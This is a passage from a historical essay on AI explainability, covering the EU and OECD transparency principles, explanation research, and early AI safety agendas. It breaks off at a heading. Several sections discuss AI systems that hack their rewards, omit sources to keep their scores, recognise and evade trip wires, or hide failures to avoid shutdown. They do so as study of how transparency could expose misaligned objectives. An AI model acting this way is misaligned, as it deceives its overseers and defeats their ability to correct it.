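In June 2018, the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI to write ethics guidelines. Its 52 members, including Floridi, came from universities, companies and civil society. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) adopted all five principles and gave explicability the motto "Operate transparently". The group wanted outsiders to be able to audit AI systems, and people with different levels of expertise to be able to understand them. It also wanted individuals to be able to ask an organization for the "baseline parameters and instructions" behind a decision. The group thought this transparency was key to citizens' trust, and warned that without trustworthy AI, people might not adopt the technology and Europe would lose its economic benefits.

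The draft also required companies to inform people of the developers' intentions, but this disclosure would not reveal a misaligned objective. The expert group came closer to addressing this problem in its requirement on human oversight, where it wrote that AI systems must "continue to behave as intended when feedback signals become sparser". It relied on testing and governance for this, and did not suggest examining the system's internal workings.

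More than 500 people and organizations commented on the draft. AlgorithmWatch's *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework* rejected the group's central idea. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that some critics said trust belongs between people and makes no sense as a feature of a machine. According to Smuha, the final text therefore makes clear that "trustworthy" also refers to the people and organizations that develop and use a system.

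The final guidelines of April 2019 have four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. They dropped beneficence, which the members had argued over and which explicability was supposed to support. The group now wanted organizations to be open about a system's capabilities and purpose, and to make its decisions explainable "to the extent possible" to the people they affect. It argued that people cannot properly contest a decision without this information.

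The group accepted other measures for black boxes, whose outputs nobody can explain. These included traceability, auditability and clear communication about what the system can do. Traceability means keeping records of the data, how people labeled it, and the algorithms, so that someone can later reconstruct how the system reached a decision. How much explicability a system needs depends on its context and on how serious a mistake would be. The group contrasted a poor shopping recommendation with a wrong assessment of whether to release a prisoner on parole.

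The final guidelines also addressed model internals in a passage on technical methods, which described explainable AI as research into a system's underlying mechanisms and noted that a neural network's parameters are hard to relate to its results. The group added that this research matters for building reliable technology as well as for explaining behavior to users. Its example was an image classifier that mistakes a school bus for an ostrich, which is a safety problem in the engineering sense.

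In July 2020 the group published its final assessment list, which the European Commission describes as a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers. Under transparency, an organization has to consider whether it can trace which data and which model led to a decision, whether it logs decisions, and whether it explains them to users. It should also keep surveying users about whether they understand the decisions. As with DARPA's evaluation, a company could meet every requirement with explanations that are easy to follow but false.

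### The argument over advanced AI

The December draft included a short section on "potential longer-term concerns", which opened with a warning that the members had not agreed on it. The section covered scenarios that seemed very unlikely at the time but could be extremely harmful, and gave three examples: AI with subjective experience, artificial moral agents that act on their own moral judgments, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) that improves itself without supervision. In a footnote, the expert group wrote that such an AGI "might lose alignment with human values" even if its designers had carefully built those values in. The group recommended investing resources in reducing uncertainty about these risks.

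This footnote describes something very like a misaligned objective. It is narrower than the safety researchers' worry because it attributes the loss of alignment to self-improvement, but ordinary training could also produce an unintended goal. The group said that the problem did not apply to current systems.

Smuha reports that long-term risks caused more discussion than any other subject, and that the members debated them "until the last hour of the last meeting". Most agreed that assessing these risks was important, but they disagreed over whether AGI and artificial moral agents were realistic enough to count. The public comments were just as divided.

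The final version kept a paragraph on longer-term concerns but removed the examples from the main text. In a footnote, the group lists AGI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and superintelligence as concerns for some people, and adds that many others consider them unrealistic. The group also removed the explanation of how a system might lose alignment, and called for regular assessments of these topics instead of investment in reducing uncertainty.

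The group worked by consensus, and all its members signed the result, which may explain why the compromise was so vague. Smuha says that the split over AGI often did not follow the division between industry, academics and civil society. In *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019), Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, gave a less friendly account of a related dispute. He had helped draft a list of "red lines" that AI in Europe should never cross, including the use of AI that people can no longer understand and control. He writes that industry representatives and other members who wanted a positive vision insisted on removing the term "red lines".

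Metzinger's proposal treated understanding a system as a condition for keeping control of it. The published guidelines separated the two. They included explicability to help people contest decisions, and neither the draft nor the final text suggests using it to find out whether an advanced system has become misaligned.

### The OECD principles and the surveys

In May 2019, 42 countries adopted the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. The principle on transparency and explainability applies to "AI actors", meaning the organizations and individuals involved in a system's life cycle, including those that deploy it. Under this principle, they should commit to "transparency and responsible disclosure", help affected people understand an outcome, and give those it harms plain information about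 the factors and logic behind it. Socitm, a British association for public-sector technology staff, summarizes the aim as ensuring that people know when they are dealing with AI and can challenge outcomes.

This is roughly what the GDPR and American credit law already required for some decisions, but it covers a much wider range of systems and has no legal force. The OECD put traceability under a separate principle on robustness, security and safety. Traceability was meant to help people analyze a system's outcomes and respond to inquiries, so record-keeping was not only for individual complaints.

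Two surveys counted how common such principles had become. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, who had also worked on AI4People, searched the web systematically for *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019) and found 84 documents. They coded the text of each and grouped related terms. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues, in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), selected 36 prominent documents and coded them for 47 principles, which they sorted into eight themes. Their groupings don't match exactly, but the closest ones compare as follows:

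| Theme | Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (84 documents) | Fjeld and colleagues (36 documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency, including explainability | 73 (87%) | 94% |
| Fairness | 68 (81%) | 100% |
| Responsibility or accountability | 60 (71%) | 97% |
| Avoiding harm, or safety and security | 60 (71%) | 81% |
| Privacy | 47 (56%) | 97% |

Fjeld and colleagues' percentages are probably higher because prominent guidelines tend to cover more topics, and because a document counted toward a theme if it contained any of the theme's principles.

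Jobin and her colleagues found that AI ethics guidelines were converging on five principles, but no principle appeared in all 84 documents, and the documents differed widely on what each principle meant. The Ethics of AI MOOC, a free online course, cites them as showing that AI ethics has quickly converged on the five. Their category of transparency included "interpretability", "explicability", "disclosure" and "communication". The 73 documents counted under transparency could therefore include one company's promise to tell customers when they were talking to a chatbot and another's promise to make its models interpretable. Jobin and her colleagues noted that many documents proposed that developers and deployers disclose more information to achieve transparency, but there was little agreement on what they should disclose.

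### Whether the duty belongs to AI or to decisions

The philosopher Scott Robbins criticized the principle in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), arguing that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, not on what kind of thing made it. If our applicant deserves a reason for the refusal, she deserves one from a loan officer as much as from a neural network. Many uses of AI carry so little risk that nobody needs an explanation, and requiring one anyway could deprive people of the benefits.

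The catch in Robbins's title is that an explanation helps us judge a decision only if we already know which considerations are acceptable, and if we know them, he argues, we can write them into ordinary software and don't need machine learning.

Much of Robbins's first argument was already in the guidelines. AI4People's recommendation covered only socially significant decisions, and the EU group's final text tied the need for explicability to how serious a mistake could be. But the guidelines placed the duty of explicability on those who develop and use AI, while Robbins would apply it to anyone who makes a decision of that kind.

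The dilemma is less convincing. Our lender could know that income and missed payments are acceptable considerations without knowing how much each should count, and it used machine learning to find the 0.5 and the 0.8. People can also recognize a bad reason they would never have thought to prohibit. Probably nobody writing rules for the pneumonia model would have banned treating asthma as a good sign, but a doctor who saw the model doing that would know something was wrong.

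Jonathan Adams defended the principle in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence in medicine* (2023), mainly against critics who thought the original four were enough. He also considered an objection similar to Robbins's, that doctors' decisions would need explaining just as much as an AI system's. Adams replied that people can explain human decisions, but not AI decisions, by their social environment. A patient knows roughly how doctors train and what hospitals expect of them, and so has some context even for a decision that no one explains. This is a good reason to care about how a decision was made as well as what it was. It also favors inspecting a model before it makes any decisions, which a duty to explain particular decisions gives people little reason to do.

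### Why disclosure and traceability were what remained

In 2019, any organization could state an AI system's purpose and log its decisions, whether or not anyone understood the model. But no company could fully explain how a large neural network reached its outputs, and the guidelines allowed for this with phrases such as "to the extent possible". An organization that met the disclosure and record-keeping duties could therefore say it had followed the principle, even if it had made no progress in understanding how its system worked.

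These duties also suited the accountability half of explicability. Records show who chose the data, who approved the model and which version made a decision, and a court or regulator needs to know this regardless of what the model has learned. The duties were also easier to agree on, because members of the EU group who disagreed about whether AGI was a serious risk could all support keeping better records.

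Records can also help an inspector. Training documentation for the learning system that hides defaults would show what the lender had rewarded, and a careful reviewer might notice the loophole. But a system that had learned to help borrowers through a bad month could produce the same logs for a long time. To tell the two systems apart, the reviewer would have to test them in situations where their goals lead to different actions, or find evidence of the goal in the model's internals.

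The EU group did want some of these duties to become law. Smuha reports that in June 2019 the group recommended that the EU consider mandatory traceability, auditability and oversight before use for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but the EU has since postponed this duty and others.

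## Who an explanation is for, 2017 to 2021

Most ethics guidelines called for AI that people could understand, but people differ in what they know and why they want an explanation. Around 2017, researchers began to argue that nobody could judge an explanation without knowing who would use it. New explanation methods were appearing quickly, and their inventors either meant different things by "interpretable" or did not define it.

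Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, attributed the confusion to several communities using the same words while wanting different things. They and others listed the people who might need an explanation, and these lists show fairly precisely whom the movement had in mind.

### Six roles around one loan

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) described six roles that people can have in relation to a machine-learning system. It distinguished explanations, which give the cause of a particular output, from transparency, which is information about the system's inner workings and training data. One of its examples was lending, which *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) later used to present the same roles.

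| Role | In the loan example | What they want | What helps them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators | The lender's developers, or an outside company | To improve the system | Both |
| Operators | The loan officer who enters the application | To enter the right data and pass on useful results | Explanations, sometimes transparency |
| Executors | Senior staff who decide what follows from a score | To make good decisions | Explanations |
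| Decision-subjects | The applicant | To challenge the decision or get a better one | Explanations, sometimes transparency |
| Data-subjects | Earlier borrowers whose records trained the system | To know how the lender uses their data | Transparency |
| Examiners | The financial regulator or ombudsman | To test, audit or investigate the system | Both |

Our refused applicant wants to hear that her missed payments lowered her score by 1.6 points and that she would have passed without them. The loan officer needs to know whether anything unusual in her file makes the 0.7 unreliable. A developer wants to know whether 0.8 is the right amount to subtract for a missed payment. The regulator may have to investigate the refusal a year later, so the lender must be able to rerun the model as it was on the day of the refusal, with both the original and altered inputs. Tomsett and colleagues point out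 that this could be very costly if the model keeps learning.

Sometimes one explanation cannot serve two of these people. A loan officer might find it easiest to judge the refusal from the files of the five past borrowers most similar to the applicant, four of whom defaulted. The lender cannot show the applicant those files, because they contain other people's finances. The regulator needs the whole formula to see how the score responds to any change, but the lender would rather keep it from applicants who might use the same information to game the score. According to *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (2016), even a designer who intends to be honest has strong incentives against transparency.

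Preece and colleagues suggested combining several explanations in layers. For a system that recognizes gorillas in wildlife pictures, the bottom layer would be a heat map tied to the model's internal states. The next layer would label the highlighted areas as features of a gorilla, and the top layer would show that the system does not mistake people for gorillas. Readers would open the layers they needed. Layering deals with differences in expertise but not with conflicts of interest, because somebody has to decide who may open which layer. Tomsett and colleagues expected the system's owner to decide.

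*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) objects that such lists are too coarse and treat roles as fixed. For example, an auditor might want the same detailed view of a model as a developer but lack a developer's training.

### Researchers as their own audience

In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) accused their colleagues of building explanations for themselves. They borrowed the idea from Alan Cooper, who had argued that software is often hard to use because programmers design it for people like themselves. They wrote that the experts who understand a model best are poor judges of what will help a layperson.

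Miller and colleagues checked this on 23 papers that researchers had recommended for a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. They set aside one survey of psychology and judged 17 of the rest to be about explainable AI. Of those, 11 cited no research on how people explain things to each other, and only one based its method on such research. Fourteen of the papers presented something that the researchers could have tested on people, but only four reported such tests. Miller and colleagues called their own survey "light", and its scoring penalized some good work. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin scored zero on citations to social science, although they had run their own experiments with people.

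Miller and colleagues were criticizing researchers who relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation. Their complaint is compatible with the view that explainable AI aimed at users, because building explanations for oneself is not the same as investigating what a model has learned. They wanted the field to replace this intuition with evidence about other people, which moved the field further toward users.

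### Contrastive, selected and social explanations

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that people want contrastive explanations. Someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of some other event, which Miller calls the foil.

The right answer can change with the foil, even when the formula and our applicant's score of 0.7 stay the same. Suppose her neighbor earns 70,000 and, like her, has missed two payments and lived at the same address for three years. His score is 3.5 − 1.6 + 0.3 = 2.2, so he gets a loan. If she asks why the lender refused her and not him, the answer is her income. Suppose also that she got a loan two years ago, when she had the same income, no missed payments and one year at her address, which gave her a score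 of 2.1. If she asks why the lender refused her this time, the answer is her missed payments.

Miller saw this as an opportunity because, as the philosopher Peter Lipton had argued, a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a plain one. The explainer only needs to know what differs between the two cases.

Explanations are also selective. An event may have countless causes, but people expect to hear one or two, and they tend to pick causes that are unusual or that somebody could have controlled. Miller and colleagues cite an experiment by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, who found that people disproportionately prefer simple explanations, even over more likely ones. Miller adds that statistics satisfy people less than causes do. If the applicant were told that 70% of people with her record default, that would not explain much unless she also learned why.

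Finally, explanations are social because they are part of a conversation. A good explainer considers what the other person already believes and says only what is relevant. A loan officer who knows that the applicant is aware of her missed payments might skip them and tell her about the cutoff.

### What selection leaves out

Selecting a few causes helps the applicant, who could do little with a list of thirty. But the explainer may leave out the causes that are important to an inspector.

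Suppose the lender's formula also subtracts 0.1 from the score of anyone who applies after midnight, and the lender gives each refused applicant only the main reason. The reference applicant from the earlier calculation of reason codes applied during the day and scores 3.5. Every refused applicant scores more than 1.5 points lower. The late application accounts for at most 0.1 of that gap, so income, missed payments and years at the address together account for more than 1.4, and at least one of them accounts for more than 0.46. The time of the application is therefore never the main reason. An auditor could read every explanation the lender has sent without learning of the rule, even though it lowers a score of 2.05 to 1.95, which the lender refuses.

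Miller explicitly concentrated on "everyday" explanations of particular events rather than the general relationships that scientists explain, on the grounds that users lose trust in systems whose behavior they cannot understand. He also distinguished finding the causes of a decision from explaining them to someone, and thought that finding them was often easier because the underlying models make the causes accessible. That was true of MYCIN, but finding the causes in a large neural network is an unsolved problem, and an inspector cannot select among them until someone has found them.

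He also accepted that an explainer's goals can differ from the listener's. He wrote that if the aim is to gain a person's trust, persuading them that a decision is correct could sometimes matter more than telling them its true cause. He did not recommend this in general, but it would be a dangerous rule for anyone trying to decide whether a system deserves trust.

### A map of explanation research

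In *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems*, Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues (2018) studied many more papers than Miller and colleagues had. They collected 289 core papers on explanation and the 12,412 papers that cited them, then used topic modeling and network analysis to find which groups of researchers built on one another's work.

The research came from areas as different as algorithmic accountability, interpretable machine learning, cognitive psychology, context-aware devices and the study of how people learn to use software. *Explaining Explanations* (2018), a survey of interpretability methods, singles out two clusters as most relevant to its subject, one joining fair, accountable and transparent algorithms with interpretable machine learning and the other covering theories of explanation. Some areas were closely connected, while others were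 mostly isolated. Abdul and colleagues argued that specialists in human-computer interaction should therefore get more involved and give powerful autonomous systems interfaces that people can understand.

The map supports Miller's complaint that explainable AI made too little use of neighboring fields. It also shows that the link between interpretability and accountability formed early. However, a citation network shows only which papers researchers cite, not who uses the resulting tools.

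### Who used explanations at work

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at roughly thirty organizations. Around twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools, and the other thirty or so described how their organizations used them. The most common users were engineers, who mainly used the tools to debug models before release. Of the eight uses the paper lists in detail, five served engineers, three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts or content moderators, and none served the people affected by the decisions.

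One organization helped lenders use Shapley values, the method behind SHAP, to explain their credit models. Before a model reached loan officers, risk analysts checked whether it relied on the features a person would use for the same task. Loan officers could see the explanations and overrule the model, but applicants did not see the explanations.

Another organization wanted to detect drivers' facial expressions. Its engineers used heat maps to check which parts of an image a model used, and discovered that a detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people often raise their cheeks when they smile. They could study one video this way, but found no useful way to combine the heat maps from 100 million frames.

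Organizations had several reasons for not showing explanations to the public. Some methods were too slow. An insurer that tried to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums kept finding the same few outliers, who were unlike other customers. Explanations could also reveal private data, or expose a pattern that an expert considered wrong. Many organizations judged explanations by whether they matched the expert's judgment. This can expose a bad model but, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, it doesn't test whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

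Bhatt and colleagues' findings weaken any claim that explainable AI served only users and regulators. DARPA had designed its program around the end user, and the ethics guidelines had promised explanations to affected people, but these organizations mostly used the tools for what Biecek and Samek call RED XAI. Bhatt and colleagues saw this as a gap between practice and the goal of transparency, so the goal had not changed. They recommended that organizations identify the intended audience, ask what it needs and then choose a method.

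The interviews are also limited evidence about practice. Most of the organizations that used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that promotes good practice, so they were probably not typical. Bhatt and colleagues chose to study explanations of single predictions. Still, no interviewee reported deploying a method that explains a whole model, although some had studied them in research. The engineers were looking for poor accuracy and accidental correlations, which concern safety in the engineering sense.

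### When an explanation serves the deployer

Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, warned that the person who receives an explanation may not be the one who benefits from it. Of the eight purposes of transparency he listed, six broadly benefit society if the explanations are faithful. These include helping developers debug a system and letting a user challenge a credit decision. The other two serve the company that deploys the system. It may explain a decision so that users feel comfortable and keep using the product, or so that they do something, such as buy what it recommends.

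He illustrated the danger with a 1978 experiment in which researchers tried to cut in line at a library photocopier. When they gave no reason, 60% of people let them. When they said they were in a rush, 94% did. But 93% also agreed when the researchers said only that they had to make copies, which is no reason. Letting someone make a few copies is a small favor. A borrower who has been refused a loan has more at stake and would probably be harder to satisfy, but an empty explanation might still satisfy a shopper who sees "recommended because of your interests."

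Weller's more troubling point is that faithfulness does not solve the problem, because a deployer can pick whichever faithful explanation suits it. Barocas and colleagues later made the same point about lenders. Miller's findings suggest another reason people might not notice, which is that they expect explanations to be selective. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) describes a related practice, "transparency-washing", in which an organization uses openness to deflect further scrutiny.

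### The examiner's place on the lists

None of these lists includes a separate role for someone who must decide whether a capable system should be trusted at all. The closest is Tomsett and colleagues' examiner, whose role includes safety testing, preferably before a system enters service. They say examiners need transparency as well as explanations. In principle, the role would cover someone looking for a misaligned objective.

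But Tomsett and colleagues' examples of examiners include advertising regulators, medical authorities and a defendant's lawyers. In their account, safety testers examine a system's possible future outputs and auditors examine past ones, using explanations that the system has stored or can produce again. They expect regulators to check whether a system respects people's rights or to ask why someone made a particular decision. They cite a 2016 research agenda on AI safety only once, when they list safety among the qualities that creators might want to improve.

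Weller included expert audits and safety testing among his eight purposes. He thought society might reasonably accept less transparency from self-driving cars if they passed their tests and accidents were extremely rare. This is sensible as long as the cars drive the same way when no one is testing them.

Preece and colleagues divided the field into developers, theorists, users and "ethicists", meaning anyone concerned with fairness, accountability and transparency. Though they admitted they might be overgeneralizing, they suggested that developers and theorists tend to prefer explanations based on a model's internals, while users and ethicists tend to prefer post-hoc ones. On this division, the people who study internals want to improve a product or advance a theory, and the people who decide whether a system is acceptable mostly see post-hoc explanations. Preece and colleagues also said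 that all four groups should worry about "unknown unknowns", and mentioned systems that recognize their own uncertainty as one response. Recognizing uncertainty would help when a system faces an unfamiliar case, but a system that has learned the wrong goal may not be uncertain.

In Bhatt and colleagues' credit example, risk analysts did examine a model before anyone relied on it. They looked for features that a person would also use. The learning system that hides defaults could pass that check by refusing credit to people because they had missed payments.

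## What early AI safety agendas wanted from transparency, 2014 to 2020

Those lists left out an examiner who decides whether to trust a capable system at all, and AI safety researchers were the obvious people to call for one. But they wrote little about transparency in their early research agendas, and when they did, they often wanted it for the same reasons as everyone else. Some of them made looking inside models central to their plans only toward 2020.

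### A mortgage algorithm and an agent with goals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the risks of AI more capable than people, wrote about transparency before it had published an agenda. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) quotes an earlier appeal for people to ask whether AI systems "work for good reasons", not only whether they work. MIRI also noted that machine learning was among the less transparent approaches to AI, and that specialists in safety-related fields were suspicious of it because they often could not interpret or validate what it had learned.

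*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 chapter by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, begins with a bank that uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that the algorithm isn't given applicants' race, but a test shows that it accepts white applicants and rejects equally qualified black ones. Bostrom and Yudkowsky write that it may be nearly impossible to find out why if the algorithm is a neural network, whereas an auditor examining a decision tree might discover that it penalizes people who used to live in poor neighborhoods.

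Citron and Pasquale could have used this example in their article on credit scoring, published the same year. Later in the chapter, Bostrom and Yudkowsky turn to AI with general intelligence. They point out that the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its moves, because if they could, it could not have played better than they did. People could not check a more general system's behavior in every situation, so they would have to verify what it is trying to do. This is very close to the problem of a misaligned objective, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky do not return to transparency as a way to solve it.

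### One line among the related problems

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote MIRI's first technical agenda in late 2014. Its three main parts covered how to design an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to make it tolerate its designers' mistakes, and how to specify its goals. Transparency did not have its own heading. Soares and Fallenstein probably saw less need for it because they hoped to derive advanced systems from mathematical principles that would make them understandable from the start.

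One of MIRI's research problems did concern a system's internals. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* calls it "ontology identification". Suppose people define a goal in terms of carbon atoms, but the system learns a model of physics that has no separate category for atoms. To know whether the system is pursuing the goal, people have to find what corresponds to carbon in the learned model. MIRI planned to work on this with toy models and formal theory, whereas researchers in mechanistic interpretability later looked for concepts inside real networks.

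The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published its own research priorities in January 2015 with an open letter that thousands of people signed. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark divided the technical work into four areas: verification (whether engineers built a system correctly), validity (whether they built the right system), security (how to deal with attacks) and control (how people can correct a system after something has gone wrong). Transparency could help with all four, but they did not make it a separate area.

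The best-known agenda came from researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wanted problems that people could study on existing machine-learning systems. They chose five, and illustrated them with a cleaning robot:

- avoiding side effects, such as knocking over a vase to clean faster
- avoiding reward hacking, such as closing its eyes so that it sees no mess
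- overseeing a system when a full evaluation of its work is too expensive to do often
- exploring safely, without trying a wet mop on an electrical outlet
- coping with conditions that differ from those in training

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) mentions transparency near the end, in a list of "related problems" that also includes privacy, fairness, security, abuse and policy, but not among its five main problems. The entry is a single question, "How can we understand what complicated ML systems are doing?", followed by four references. At least three of these are about visualizing what neural networks have learned, and Chris Olah wrote or co-wrote two of them. Amodei and colleagues expected fruitful overlap between the related problems and the five main ones, but did not say what it might be.

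The loan system that hides defaults is a case of reward hacking, so Amodei and colleagues' section on that problem shows most clearly what they thought would help. They suggest ten approaches, and none involves people examining what a trained system has learned. One is a trip wire, which the lender could set by deliberately leaving its default records open to editing and stopping the system if it ever changed one. They warn that a capable enough system might recognize the trap and avoid it while still misbehaving in less obvious ways. Inspecting the system's internals would be a natural backup, but they do not propose it.

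They mention transparency briefly in two other places, both times as a property of how an agent behaves. First, they suggest training an agent so that an observer can easily infer its goal from its actions, which they call "goal transparency". Second, they suggest showing an agent its true reward only occasionally, so that it has a reason to communicate openly. For example, a robot that hides dirt under the rug may please its user for now, but it can then no longer use the user's reaction to predict the reward it will get after a thorough inspection.

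### Informed oversight

In July 2016, a month after *Concrete Problems*, MIRI published a second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch. It assumed that advanced AI might resemble the machine learning of the time. One of its eight topics was informed oversight, the problem of how to train a system to help its overseer judge its actions accurately. Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, had described this problem earlier that year. Taylor also gave a talk on the agenda, and MIRI published a written version as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. The first difficulty she lists there is that a highly capable system's actions are hard to evaluate.

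Plagiarism is a simple example. Suppose an overseer trains a system to write original stories and scores each one out of ten. The system's own stories earn 6. A story copied from an obscure author earns 9 if the overseer does not notice and 0 if they do. If the overseer catches a copy with probability p, copying earns on average

9 × (1 − p)

This is more than 6 whenever p is below one third. An overseer who catches one copy in ten therefore gives copying an average score of 8.1, and training will push the system toward plagiarism. Even an overseer cleverer than the system may not catch the copying, because the overseer would have to search millions of books for a source the system already has.

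The system could solve the problem by attaching a report that names its source. But it scores 0 if it names the source, so the same training teaches it to leave the source out. The overseer needs either a way to reward honest reports or a way to check the report against the system's internals.

In informed oversight, as in most of the explanation research covered so far, a system gives a person reasons for what it did. But DARPA's evaluators and researchers on recourse did not have to worry that the system might gain by misleading the person. In informed oversight, that person also controls the system's rewards, so the system can gain reward by hiding things, and a report that satisfies the person is weak evidence that the report is accurate. Of the ideas in these agendas, informed oversight came closest to stating what an explanation would have to do to expose a misaligned objective.

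The Future of Life Institute later drew up a map of research topics that borrowed heavily from MIRI's two agendas and *Concrete Problems*. The map has separate entries for informed oversight, the interpretability of black boxes and detailed audit trails.

### What the Asilomar principles asked for

In January 2017 the institute held a conference at Asilomar in California, where researchers agreed on 23 principles for AI, two of which concern transparency. Under "failure transparency", it should be possible to find out why an AI system caused harm. Under "judicial transparency", an autonomous system involved in a court's decision should provide a satisfactory explanation that a competent human authority can audit.

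Both principles are about accountability. One applies after something has gone wrong, and the other would have supported Eric Loomis's case. Under a separate principle, people should be able to ensure that the goals of highly autonomous systems align with human values, but neither that principle nor any of the five on longer-term issues mentions transparency. So even a group that took the risks of very advanced AI seriously, at a meeting arranged by a safety organization, wanted transparency mainly so that someone could be held accountable for a failure.

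### A week on transparency in Berkeley

Researchers from the two communities had already met in 2016, when MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research center at Oxford, held talks and workshops in Berkeley from May 27 to June 17. The institute reported that more than 50 people from 25 institutions took part, with about 15 present on a typical day.

The first week of MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* was on transparency. The organizers wrote that people often cannot understand an AI system's internal states and reasoning, which makes its behavior harder to predict and its errors harder to correct. They wanted to see how transparent systems could become without losing capabilities. They also noted that a system able to plan might have reasons to conceal failures that would lead people to shut it down, but they put this under robustness, the second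 week's topic.

Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, introduced the safety workshop on transparency. His slides, *Issues Concerning AI Transparency* (Dietterich, 2016), listed trust first among the reasons for wanting transparency. To judge an explanation, he suggested checking whether users act appropriately on it, whether they know when to trust the system and when not to, and whether they can predict what it will do. He put two question marks after user satisfaction. About eleven weeks later, DARPA set nearly the same standard, telling bidders that a user of an explainable system should be able to say "I know when to trust you". DARPA had formulated its program in 2015, so the two may have arrived at the standard independently.

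Dietterich also raised questions that DARPA's measures largely did not cover. He asked how to ensure that explanations reflect how a system actually works, and suggested changing a component to see whether the system responds as the explanation implies. He wanted to rule out hidden back doors and warned that artificial tests may contain "tells", accidental signs that an AI system can exploit.

He was also skeptical about users. He recalled that companies selling expert systems in the 1980s found that customers insisted on an explanation facility but nobody used it. People, he said, were surprisingly willing to trust a system after a little experience with it. If he was right, the physicians who ranked explanation first in 1981 may have cared more about knowing that explanations were available than about using them.

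### Safety grants for explanations

The Future of Life Institute had also funded explanation research directly. It announced in *$11M AI safety research program launched* that 37 research teams would share about $7 million from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. It later gave the first round's total as $6.5 million. Two grants of $200,000 each had explanation in their titles, together making up about 6% of the money.

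One grant went to Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University for "Explanations for Complex AI Systems". Her team's CoBots were wheeled robots that carried objects and guided visitors around a university building. They spent much of their time out of sight, so Veloso wanted them to describe their trips. *AI Researcher Manuela Veloso* (Kumar, 2016) describes how the team turned each robot's logs into sentences with an adjustable level of detail. A developer could get a long account that included battery levels, while a visitor might hear only how long it takes to get between two offices.

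The sentences came from records of what the robot had sensed and done, so they had a factual basis, much like MYCIN's explanations. They also served the familiar purpose of building trust. Veloso's summary for the institute says that robots must be able to explain themselves if they are to be safe, "accepted and trusted by humans". A safety grant had paid for explanations that varied with the listener, an approach that Preece, Tomsett and their colleagues would soon recommend.

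Dietterich received the other grant, which the Future of Life Institute describes in *Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation*. Although the title mentions explanation, the summary and abstract discuss only how a system can act safely when it encounters something its designers did not model. *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016) reports an early experiment in which the team showed classifiers objects from categories missing from their training data. With more training data, one common type of classifier became more confident that these objects belonged to categories it had been trained on.

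The team's solution gives each object an anomaly score and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. The difficulty is choosing a threshold that catches, say, 99% of unfamiliar objects without labeled examples of them. Suppose a self-driving car's cameras record 10,000 objects, and engineers estimate that 10% are unfamiliar. In the training data, 5% of familiar objects score above a certain threshold, so the engineers can expect about 450 alarms from the 9,000 familiar objects. If there are 1,440 alarms in total, about 990 must come from the 1,000 unfamiliar objects, which means the threshold catches about 99% of them.

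This is useful safety research in the engineering sense, but it detects unfamiliar objects, not unintended goals. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017), a presidential address to the main professional society for AI, included misspecified goals among five things that AI must be robust to. Its example was a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as soon as possible and is taken literally. Dietterich treated this as a kind of human error, and spent the rest of the address on gaps and mistakes in a system's model of the world.

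### From a $200,000 grant to a $6.5 million one

Alan Fern, Dietterich's colleague at Oregon State, worked on both AI safety and explainable AI. Kumar's list of presentations from Dietterich's grant includes a talk on explaining uncertainty that Fern and Dietterich gave together at the Berkeley series. In 2017 Fern began leading one of DARPA's explainable AI teams, whose experiment with heat maps and reward bars in a strategy game is described earlier. Oregon State University announced that the team had eight professors and a $6.5 million grant. Its reports name Fern, Margaret Burnett and Fuxin Li as members, but it is unclear from them whether Dietterich was one of the other five.

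DARPA's grant to this one team was as large as the institute's entire first round of safety grants. Fern said at the time that nobody would use such systems for critical applications without some trust, and that explanations were an important way to build it. He could move from one funder to the other without changing his research interests. But in 2017, a researcher who wanted to study explanations could find far more money for work on users' trust than on misaligned objectives.

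### Researchers who joined the two subjects

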